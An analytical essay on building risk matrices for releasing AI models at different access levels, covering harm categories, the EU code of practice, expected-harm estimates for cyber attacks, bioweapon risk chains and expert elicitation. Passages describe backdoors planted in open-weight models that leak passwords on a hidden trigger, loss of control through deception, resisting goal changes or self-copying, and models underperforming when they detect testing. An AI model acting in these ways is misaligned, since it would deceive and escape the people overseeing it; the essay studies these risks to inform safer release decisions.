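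Cyber attack is the clearest example. If open weights help defenders find and repair flaws, the cell should reflect the lower risk of attacks. Tse and colleagues list this among the benefits of open weights, because defenders can inspect and adapt a model on their own infrastructure without depending on a few providers, but they don't think the benefits settle whether any particular model's weights should be public. Brammer leaves the balance between attackers and defenders to a separate project, although she lets outside scrutiny lower the ratings for bias. A consistent matrix would treat the cyber attack and bias rows alike. Benefits unrelated to a row's harm, such as cheaper software or better privacy, should stay out of its cells, and decision-makers can weigh them separately.

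Much of the evidence is expert judgment. Brammer says no known study had identified outcomes of taking the human out of the loop, so all seven ratings in that row are the working group's best estimate. The capability overhang ratings rely on limited research and the group's consensus. These two rows make up a third of the matrix. The seven ratings for the race to the bottom rest on an assumption about the market. Judgment was probably the best method available in 2023, and Brammer flags where she used it. But the table gives these cells the same five labels as the better-supported ones, so anyone who copies it without the explanations leaves out that warning.

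### Harms, causes and failures of governance

Only two of the six rows, malicious use and reinforcing bias, clearly describe harm to people. The race to the bottom is a pressure that makes careless development more likely. Capability overhang is a gap in the developer's knowledge, and it matters because of what someone might later do with the undiscovered ability. Taking the human out of the loop is a way of running a system, and it may lead to harm or only to a minor scheduling error. Compliance failure is a breakdown of governance, and its consequences depend on which rule someone broke.

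Mixing these kinds of category leads to double counting. Suppose users of a downloadable model discover that it can find software flaws, an ability its developer never tested for, and a criminal gang then uses it against a hospital. That attack involves capability overhang, malicious use and a breach of the model's terms of use. If the developer had rushed its testing to beat a rival, the attack would also involve the race to the bottom. Someone who adds up the cells rated high would count it up to four times.

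IST's later work on compliance shows more plainly that the category "compliance failure" does not tell an assessor what kind of harm to expect. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) defines compliance failure as not following laws, government guidance, accepted norms, standards, voluntary commitments or an organisation's own policies. It sorts eleven failures in other industries into three types. In institutional failures, leaders do not build a culture of compliance. In procedural failures, staff training and internal procedures don't match the organisation's policies. In performance failures, a person or automated system does not do what it should. The cases include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which passengers died, the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, in which people lost jobs, and the false blood-test claims of Theranos, whose patients received inaccurate results.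 Compliance failure helps explain how all three happened, although the harms were different.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade also discuss algorithmic bias as one of the main compliance problems in AI, alongside privacy and consent. Brammer's matrix rates the risk of compliance failure at the query API as low but the risk of reinforcing bias there as high. If a hosted model's bias leads to unlawful discrimination, the company also has a serious compliance problem, so the two ratings can't both be right for that case.

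An assessor can still take these categories into account across several rows without giving each its own row. For example, a developer that is racing a competitor should have less confidence in its own ratings, and one that often breaks its own rules should not claim much protection from its safeguards.

### The categories in use now

AI companies and regulators now organise much of their work on severe risk by domain. The usual domains include biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Some developers also track automated AI research, meaning a model's ability to do the work of building better models.

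The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has a similar list. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirement to cover specific types of risk a step beyond existing practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

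The code keeps these risks separate from their causes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a non-exhaustive list of potential sources of risk: 14 capabilities, such as operating autonomously or evading human oversight; 10 propensities, such as resisting changes to a model's goals; and 13 other factors. These other factors include release strategy, the number of users, how easily someone can remove the model's guardrails, and whether someone could steal the weights. Access is therefore a possible cause of every risk the code lists. Most of IST's rows would also move to this list of causes. Autonomy and weak oversight would contribute to loss of control, and discriminatory bias appears as a propensity of the model.

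The code also lists characteristics of risks that help explain why access affects some rows differently from others. Some risks grow with reach, meaning the number of people who use the model, and biased output is mostly of this kind. Others, such as biological weapons, have an asymmetric impact, so a few people can cause enormous harm.

Domain categories can hide differences too. Manipulation could mean using a model for a propaganda campaign, which is harder to stop once the weights are public, or a popular assistant steering its users' opinions, which depends mostly on how many people use it. One rating for both would be misleading. If a developer used only the four specified risks as its rows, it would leave out bias, the row whose pattern differed most from the others in IST's matrix. The code includes discrimination among the wider risks that providers should consider, but a company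 that wants a quick table could easily omit it.

Which rows are useful also depends on whose decision the matrix supports. In 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for organisations that run open-weight models themselves. It sorts 30 specific types of risk under five headings: bias, harmful content, cyber security, data protection, and the way people interact with AI. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in the guidance that openness alone does not determine a system's risk.

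From this perspective, the person who downloads a model can be the victim, a danger that most lists for developers miss. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the altered model through a coding tool, a hidden trigger made it leak the project's passwords and keys. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that users check a cryptographic signature to confirm that a file matches the one the developer published, because testing a model's behaviour cannot confirm this.

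### Two tests for a row

A category should have its own row if it describes a distinct route to harm and its rating can change with access. The first condition requires that an assessor can say who or what causes the harm, how, and to whom, without relying on another row. The second condition excludes problems that a release decision can't affect. For example, the electricity used to train a model has already been consumed by the time the developer chooses between an API and a download, so its environmental impact should be considered when deciding whether to train the model.

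| Possible row | Distinct route to harm | Effect of access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes: someone uses the model to help make or spread a weapon | Filters, vetting and bans work only while the provider hosts the model |
| Cyber attack | Yes: someone uses the model to break into or damage computer systems | Wider access helps attackers and defenders |
| Manipulation | Two: a user runs a campaign, or an assistant steers its own users | Open weights matter more for the campaign, and user numbers for the assistant |
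| Biased output | Yes: ordinary use leads to unfair treatment | Risk grows with reach, while scrutiny can reduce it |
| Tampered copies | Yes: an attacker alters a model and the person who runs it suffers | Mainly a risk of downloads |
| Automated AI research | Not by itself: it speeds up the creation of other dangerous systems | A well-equipped developer may gain most through internal use |
| Capability overhang | No: somebody or something has to use the new ability | Affects confidence in the other ratings |
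| Compliance failure | No: the harm depends on the broken rule | Affects how far assessors should trust safeguards |
| Race to the bottom | No: haste makes other harms more likely | Affects how far assessors should trust the developer's testing |

Automated AI research is the hardest category to decide on. The EU code lists it as a capability that may give rise to risk, and also counts autonomous AI improvement under loss of control. A developer may still have good reason to set a capability threshold for it, which is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a restricted release. A threshold is a warning sign, so it doesn't have to describe a complete route to harm, but a row in a matrix does. If a company thinks automated research would let a small group build powerful systems in secret, it should name that harm and rate it. The highest rating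 could then fall in an unusual place, the column for internal use, where the developer has its best models and most of its computing power.

Broad categories may also need splitting. The EU code's definition of weapons risk covers both lowering the barriers for malicious people and increasing the damage they can do. A novice following instructions may give up when a hosted model refuses, while a trained scientist with money can run the weights of a large model. A change in access would affect the two differently, so a developer could reasonably give them separate rows. But a matrix with 30 rows and seven columns has 210 cells, and a team with evidence for only a few of them would do better with fewer rows.

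### Whether loss of control belongs

Loss of control is harder to place in the matrix. The EU code defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because the model deceives people, resists changes to its goals or copies itself. This is clearly a route to harm, but there is disagreement over whether publishing the weights makes it more likely.

Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework's risk identification, arguing that there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than hosted release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, developed the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and has an interest in how assessors judge them. The argument still deserves to be considered on its merits,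 because a model might be just as likely to deceive its users on its developer's servers as on somebody else's.

Tse and colleagues adopt a set of red lines, or outcomes they consider unacceptable, that includes loss of control. Developers should not release a model that crosses one until they have evaluated it again. This is consistent if the risk is equally serious at every level of access, because it would then be a reason to hold back the model itself and would not help anyone choose between an API and a download. But they also say that open weights widen the range of possible threats, and their list of threats includes misaligned models, whose goals differ from what people intend. They also expect fine-tuning by the community to make behaviour less predictable. Both points suggest that access could matter.

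The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that developers effectively cannot shut down systems that other people build on released or leaked weights. This gives only limited support for including a loss-of-control row, because the person running a copy can usually still switch it off, and loss of control in the EU's sense happens when that person can't either. Access level matters mainly after such a failure, when only a host could still withdraw the model everywhere at once.

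Public weights also let people remove protections that may keep a system under supervision. Brammer thought that developers' design choices mainly determine whether the human is taken out of the loop, but that more access lets more people change those choices. She gave the example of Gorilla, a model that could call other software without human approval, which researchers at Berkeley built on Meta's downloadable LLaMA. A model that tried to escape would not need to steal its own weights from a secure server if anyone could download them, although it would still need computers to run on.

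However, loss of control may be most dangerous inside the company that made the model, where staff may give it access to valuable code, large numbers of chips and the training of its successors. The EU code counts AI models among the insider threats that a developer should guard against. Open weights may also reduce the risk in the long run, since some research on understanding and correcting models requires direct access to their parameters, as Tse and colleagues note. The risk might therefore be high for internal use, lower for a well-monitored API and higher again for public weights, but nobody has enough evidence to be confident of this pattern.

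With much the same shortage of evidence, Brammer's working group estimated a rise from low to high, while Tse and colleagues left the row out. The EU code leans towards assessing the risk, because its precautionary principle applies especially where scientific data are too thin for a complete assessment. Including the row seems better, since a reader could take a missing row to mean that the risk is zero or the same at every level. The cells can be marked "unknown", with a provisional range beside them. Researchers could start to fill them in by checking whether models that users have fine-tuned and passed on evade oversight more often than the originals.

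## Rating likelihood and severity at each access level

Each cell of a risk matrix combines how likely a harm is at that access level with how bad it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three ways to express likelihood and severity. Assessors can use words such as "likely" and "severe", bands of numbers such as a 1–5% chance or 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, or exact figures. IST's matrix uses words, which is the quickest way to fill 42 cells, but readers can't tell how much worse "high" is than "medium".

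### Word scales and Cox's objections

Attaching numbers to severity labels helps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 AI risks on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" covers up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. As worded, these definitions leave a loss of $50 billion without a label, and "severe" covers both 200 deaths and 900,000. The steps may also not match across types of harm. Lasting authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic, alongside a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths.

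A single rating also has to combine severity with likelihood, and this causes further trouble. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of tables that have frequency on one axis and severity on the other. These differ from a matrix of harms and access levels, but an assessor needs something like one, if only in mind, to turn "fairly likely" and "very bad" into one rating for a cell. Here is an invented example:

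| Chance per year | Harm under $10 million | Harm of $10 million to $1 billion | Harm over $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

A 9% yearly chance of $900 million in damage has an expected loss of $81 million a year, and the grid rates it "medium". An 11% chance of $11 million in damage has an expected loss of only $1.2 million, but the grid rates it "high" because both numbers fall just over a boundary. The grid therefore ranks the two risks in the wrong order, although the first has 67 times the expected loss of the second. It also gives a "medium" to a 2% chance of $20 million in damage, which has an expected loss of $400,000, about 1/200 of the first risk's.

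Cox showed that a typical risk matrix may correctly and clearly rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a US military safety standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. The errors are worst when common harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. Cox found that decisions based on the matrix can then be worse than random ones. Much AI misuse probably follows this pattern, with many small frauds and very few attacks on power stations.

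He also objected that the ratings depend on the assessor. The consequences of an attack are uncertain, so two assessors can give the same risk opposite ratings if one pictures the typical outcome and the other the worst. IST's working group had a version of this problem when it raised its ratings for risks that nobody understood well. An assessor who counted only demonstrated harm would have lowered them.

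Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgments behind each rating, but did not tell people to stop using them. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, defends them as a way to get people talking, and thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. That is a fair defence of using them in a workshop, but a developer who uses the ratings to justify a release should at least publish the numbers each rating word stands for, and record likelihood and severity separately before combining them.

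### Expected harm

Assessors can avoid reversed rankings by multiplying numbers instead of combining verbal ratings. Expected harm is the number of attempts (N) times the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) times the harm per success (h). If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs the victim $20,000, the expected harm is $2 million a year. AI can raise any of the three numbers by drawing in new attackers, helping more attempts succeed or letting attackers go after richer targets. The harm AI adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it, so the estimate depends heavily on how assessors define that baseline.

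Expected harm doesn't distinguish many smaller losses from a small chance of a very large one. A thousand frauds that cost $1 million each have the same expected harm as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster, but most people would worry more about the disaster. Regulators in other industries often deal with this by setting separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

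Those limits are examples of risk thresholds, which state how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should set risk thresholds too, but shouldn't let them determine release decisions. They recommend that a company first choose the level of risk it will accept, then model how a dangerous ability could lead to harm, and use the results to help set its capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds, because a company can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can estimate the deaths or financial losses the model might cause.

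They have several reasons for this caution. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and estimates are least reliable for rare disasters. The relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. But when Koessler and colleagues were writing, developers mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm. Leaving out likelihood in this way can make thresholds needlessly strict if, for example, few malicious people would ever have access to the model.

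### An expected-harm calculation for cyber attacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm from cyber attacks separately for each access level. Its example is a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues start by estimating that cybercrime would cause $500 billion of harm a year without AI. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, then combined the results with global spending on cybersecurity. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower limit because many victims never report.

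They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, two in each of five tiers ranging from low-skill criminals to states. The table shows the total for each tier.

| Tier | Typical attacks | Harm without AI ($ billion a year) | Harm added by public hosted access ($ billion a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Phishing for passwords, common malware | 120 | 26.40 |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 |
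| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against larger companies | 150 | 18.00 |
| 4 | Attacks through unknown software flaws or through suppliers | 60 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Disruption of infrastructure, compromise on a national scale | 30 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 500 | 67.90 |

In the phishing entry, criminals without AI make 80 million attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model at Mythos Preview's level would lead to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing phishers also used the model and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, their 80 million attempts would add another $16 billion.

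For tier 3, Anterola and colleagues set the success rate of the extra attacks at 60%, because Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts when the UK AI Security Institute tested it. For tiers 4 and 5, they assume that AI mostly draws in less skilled people who fail against hard targets, so they set the rate at 1% or lower. As a result, the most sophisticated attacks add almost nothing to the total.

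### The exposure multiplier

The $67.9 billion assumes public hosted access. To cover the other access levels, Anterola and colleagues multiply each tier's added harm by an exposure multiplier, which is the harm expected at one access level divided by the harm expected at public hosted access. A multiplier of 0.1 means a tenth of the harm. The formula is

s = A × C × T × D + L

- A, actor access, is the share of the tier's attackers who can get to the model. Identity checks lower it.
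- C, capability retention, is how much of the model's ability those attackers can still use. Filters and refusal training lower it.
- T, throughput, is how much work they can get out of the model. Rate limits lower it.
- D, detection failure, is how much of their activity the provider misses. Monitoring lowers it.
- L, leakage, is exposure that bypasses all of these controls, for example through stolen weights.

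The first four factors are multiplied because an attacker has to get past each control in turn. Suppose half of a tier's attackers gain access, keep 80% of the model's ability, work at half speed and escape detection half the time. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1. Leakage is added because someone with a stolen copy doesn't face the provider's controls. Leakage of 0.01 raises the multiplier to 0.11.

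Anterola and colleagues use these multipliers:

| Access level | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Added harm ($ billion a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 135.8 |
| Public hosted access | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.9 |
| Safety-filtered public access | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 39.3 |
| Trusted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.32 |
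| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under 0.01 |

Public weights score above 1 because users can copy and fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. Filters reduce harm by slightly less than half. The score for trusted access varies most between tiers of attacker, because a petty scammer rarely passes an identity check, while a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

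The tier totals reproduce the last column. For trusted access:

26.40 × 0.001 + 23.25 × 0.005 + 18.00 × 0.009 + 0.24 × 0.045 + 0.01 × 0.090
= 0.026 + 0.116 + 0.162 + 0.011 + 0.001
= 0.316, or about $0.32 billion a year.

Half of what remains comes from tier 3, the professional gangs that might use front companies or stolen accounts.

The same numbers can be used to set a target for safeguards. Anterola and colleagues take $1 billion a year as a reference point, from a California law that counts a single incident with more than $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. To meet it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public hosted access ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). A limit of $500 million would require about 0.7%. Safety-filtered access leaves exposure at 58%, about 40 times too high for the $1 billion target. Trusted access, at just under 0.5%, meets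 it.

### Testing the calculation

Anterola and colleagues say that the multipliers are their own guesses. Replacing them would require audits of how often identity checks accept impostors, how often jailbreaks work, how often criminals take over approved accounts, and how well the developer protects the weights.

Some of the guesses fit poorly with how developers give trusted access in practice. In tier 5, nearly every attacker is assumed to pass the identity check, so a multiplier of 0.09 means that the remaining controls stop about 90% of the exposure. The equivalent figure for safety-filtered public access is 55% at best. But developers often remove filters for trusted users, as Anthropic did with the cyber classifiers on Mythos 5, so monitoring would have to be very good to make up the difference. This mismatch hardly affects the total, because tier 5 adds so little. Tier 2 matters much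 more, because if the tier 2 multiplier for trusted access were 0.035 instead of 0.005, trusted access would pass $1 billion on its own.

Leakage could matter even more. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights and publishes them. Public weights have a multiplier of 2, so this risk contributes 0.02, or about $1.4 billion a year if the weights stay public for the whole year. That exceeds the 1.5% target before counting any other misuse, and it applies to internal use as much as to trusted access. The near-zero row for internal use is therefore correct only if the developer's security makes theft of the weights very unlikely.

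The calculation also sets the benefits of defence to zero, although companies can use the same model to find flaws, filter phishing emails and respond to attacks. Anterola and colleagues test this assumption for tiers 1 and 2, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defence offsets half of the added harm in those tiers, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it offsets all of it, about $18.25 billion remains. Defence would also have to work against professional intrusions to bring the total near $1 billion.

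A harder problem is that low-skill crime supplies most of the total. Tiers 1 and 2 account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion, and that portion comes from assumptions about how many more scams people would attempt. The simulated attack result affects only tier 3, so a model that never completed the attack would still score about $49.9 billion. GPT-5.5, which completed it twice in ten attempts, scores about $55.9 billion. By this measure, public hosted access to a far weaker model would also exceed the limit, by a factor of 50. One reason is that the comparison is with a world without AI, so the calculation attributes to a new model help that scammers can already get from older ones.

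The $1 billion reference point makes this worse, because the California figure applies to a single incident. The calculation instead adds up millions of crimes over a year, most costing $10,000 to $20,000 each, so a total above $1 billion doesn't show whether a catastrophe is likely.

Tier 3 also has an inconsistency. Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance of completing such an attack a second way, by multiplying the probabilities of each phase from initial access to making money from it, and get 8.4% instead of 60%. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. With the lower figure, tier 3 adds about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

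None of these objections alone overturns the claim that public hosted access to a model like Mythos Preview adds more than $1 billion a year in harm. For the claim to be false, the inputs would have to overstate the harm by a combined factor of 68. With cybercrime at $100 billion, the bottom of its confidence interval, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. The claim fails only if several objections hold at once. For example, with $100 billion of cybercrime, complete defence against low-skill attacks and the 8.4% success rate, the added harm drops to about $0.55 billion. However, Anterola and colleagues note that they may have underestimated the number of attacks, since software that attacks by itself isn't limited by the number of criminals.

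The conclusion about trusted access is much weaker, because a few plausible changes to the multipliers reverse it. The 1.5% target is best read as a rough guide to how strict safeguards need to be. It ranges from about 0.7% to 7.4% across the confidence interval for cybercrime, so a developer claiming that vetting makes a release safe would need to show that it excludes well over 90% of exposure. No evidence supports the claim that public weights are exactly twice as dangerous as public hosted access, and that ratio is unlikely to be the same for a scammer with a laptop and a state with its own data centre.

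### Why biological weapons resist the same treatment

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but don't calculate a number. Cyber assessors can check their estimates against breach reports, records of software flaws and simulated attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. The number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the harm per success is a guess about an event that hasn't happened. Experts can improve these estimates by debating them, but they won't have data to settle their disagreements.

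The task also contains physical steps where information helps less. The attacker must plan, obtain materials, enhance the agent, prepare it for use, spread it and avoid detection. In a simplified four-step example, a group might have a 50% chance of planning well, a 10% chance of obtaining what it needs, a 5% chance of producing the agent and a 10% chance of releasing it effectively. Its chance of completing all four steps would be 1 in 4,000. Even a chatbot that made the planning perfect would raise this only to 1 in 2,000. An AI system that helped with laboratory work and raised the chance of production from 5% to 25% would raise the overall chance to 1 in 800.

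This limits how much risk information can add, but does not make the information harmless. If one group tried each year and success killed a million people, perfect planning would add 250 expected deaths a year in this example. The limit is also higher than a simple chain suggests, because attackers may have several ways to complete a step. If there are three independent ways to obtain materials and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Anterola and colleagues expect such alternatives mainly in obtaining and spreading the agent, and warn that modelling only one route per step underestimates the risk.

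The available measurements also show strong knowledge but leave the practical help uncertain. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models scored about 52% and human experts about 22%. In Anthropic's trials, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on protocols as those without it. The figure rose to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both changes may be noise. A model might also give less help than it could if it detects that it is in a trial.

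The physical barriers may not last. Anterola and colleagues cite Brent and McKelvey, who reported in 2025 that current models could guide users through recovering live poliovirus from commercially bought DNA. They also cite AI systems that design gene edits or assist laboratory workers through smart glasses and robots. None of this work shows anyone making a complete weapon, but it means assessors can't assume a difficult laboratory step will stay difficult.

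An assessor can still fill in the bioweapons row without a dollar figure or a death count. Each cell can state which steps the model helps with at that access level, which kinds of attacker it would help, and how uncertain the rating is. Moving from hosted access to public weights clearly removes filters and bans, so the assessor can be fairly confident that risk rises, but not about how much. Using the multiplier of 2 from the cyber calculation would be false precision.

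### Who makes the estimates

Because records are sparse, most of these numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent. Many exercises use some form of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of rank and personality and reveals when experts disagree only because they read a question differently.

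Ratings still depend heavily on how the question is worded. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued. The researchers caution that these figures summarise beliefs and that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line. They asked about AI as a whole, so the answers can't fill a matrix cell for one model at one access level.

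Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked much narrower questions. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part in a study of ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert estimated how ten factors, such as the number of attackers or the chance of getting into a network, would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test task. They did this for tasks at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates each. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After an online discussion, all the experts estimated again.

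The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the test tasks got harder. This is a problem for expected-harm calculations because two of the three numbers in N × P × h are quantities. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Some experts were also much better than others at giving wide ranges when their estimates were far from the group's.

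Murray and colleagues tried replacing the human experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity specialists. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were sometimes 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, AI's effect on total risk could be more than ten times as large using the human estimates as using the model's. The choice of who makes the estimates can therefore change the result more than most safeguards would. Partly for this reason, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

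Ranges make this uncertainty visible. If N, P and h could each be three times higher or lower than the best guess, their product could be up to 27 times higher or lower. All three are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each number from an expert's range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to show how often each result occurs. Anterola and colleagues skipped this step, which is why their table gives $0.32 billion for trusted access instead of a range. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), there is little guidance on how to present such estimates without hiding uncertainty, and a single risk may cover a family of scenarios that one score can't represent.

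In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues consulted experts but assumed that attackers could use all of the model's abilities, so their results belong in the column for public weights, or for a hosted model whose safeguards have failed. Anterola and colleagues covered every access level in theirs, but supplied the multipliers themselves. A better study would use Murray and colleagues' careful method to ask experts about identity checks, filters and monitoring, and would combine the answers with audits.

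Raters need to know which attacker to assume. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Such a scheme is needed because the safety policies of twelve developers describe attackers inconsistently or not at all. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others write only of "terrorists" or "low-skilled" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. The open-weight developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little on the subject, though they have the least control after release.

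Likelihood estimates depend on exactly which attacker is assumed. RAND's five attacker tiers, which Anterola and colleagues adapted, include a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. That person may be able to run an attack five times, while a well-funded group could run it a hundred times. If one success is enough and each run independently has a 2% chance of working, the professional has about a 10% chance of succeeding and the group about 87%. A test that allows five attempts would give a reasonable estimate for the professional but one that is far too low for the group.

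Profiles don't solve the problem of incentives, since a developer can choose a convenient attacker as easily as a convenient number. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking outside assessors to estimate one step each. For a biological attack, one person might judge how much the model helps with obtaining materials and another how much it helps with release. Neither would know which estimate would bring the total below the company's limit.

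## Marginal risk: what a release adds to existing tools

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It excludes help that criminals can already get from older models, which the cyber calculation for Mythos Preview included. Absolute risk covers all the harm people would do with the model, including harm they could have done without it. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm, compared with not having it.

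An invented example shows how absolute risk, uplift and marginal risk differ. A thousand fraudsters each make one attempt a year. Without AI, 10% succeed. With a model anyone can already download, 15% succeed, and with a new model 16% would. If everyone switches to the new model, its absolute risk is 160 successful frauds a year. Its uplift is 6 percentage points over no AI. Its marginal risk is only 10 frauds a year, because 150 would have happened with the existing model.

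### Six steps

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure for working out marginal risk, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. NTIA drew on the same idea in its report on open weights that year. The steps are:

1. Threat identification. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Existing risk. Establish how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
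3. Existing defences. Describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well it works.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Show what open weights add, given the answers to steps 2 and 3. The comparison can be with the world as it is or with a more restricted release of the same model.
5. Ease of new defences. Ask how defenders could adapt, including by using the models themselves.
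6. Uncertainty and assumptions. State what the conclusion depends on.

Marginal risk is fairly easy to assess for phishing. The threat is a low-skilled scammer who plans the fraud and uses a model to write emails that look personal. Scammers already send enormous numbers of such emails, so there is a baseline to measure. Email services and operating systems have filters that catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. A model's ability to write these emails at low cost is therefore weak evidence of marginal risk, since they were already cheap to produce. An assessor would need to show that the model's emails get past the filters more often or fool more of the people who read them. Defenders can improve the filters, partly with AI. This assessment mainly assumes that the filters keep working, which email providers can check.

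Marginal risk is much harder to assess for biological weapons. The threat is clear, since someone without training could obtain or make a pathogen that starts a pandemic. But almost nobody has tried, so step 2 gives no baseline rate. Step 3 gives a mix of defences and other obstacles, including controls on buying materials, the small number of researchers able to assemble an influenza virus, and people's existing immunity to historical pathogens. For step 4, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies, both released by early 2024, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet. Anthropic's later trials with Claude Opus 4 suggest that finding is out of date, though information may not be the main barrier.

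The proposed new defences include legal liability, insurance and checks on DNA orders, and there is little evidence of how well they would stop a determined group. The rating therefore depends mostly on the assumptions stated in step 6. The marginal risk would be higher if someone could fine-tune a model on biological data until it helped design new pathogens, and lower if the web already gives an attacker most of what a model would. Two careful assessors could follow all six steps and still disagree about the rating, but they would know which assumption they disagreed about.

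### What earlier studies had established

Kapoor and colleagues picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored how fully it covered each step.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Malware | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
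| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
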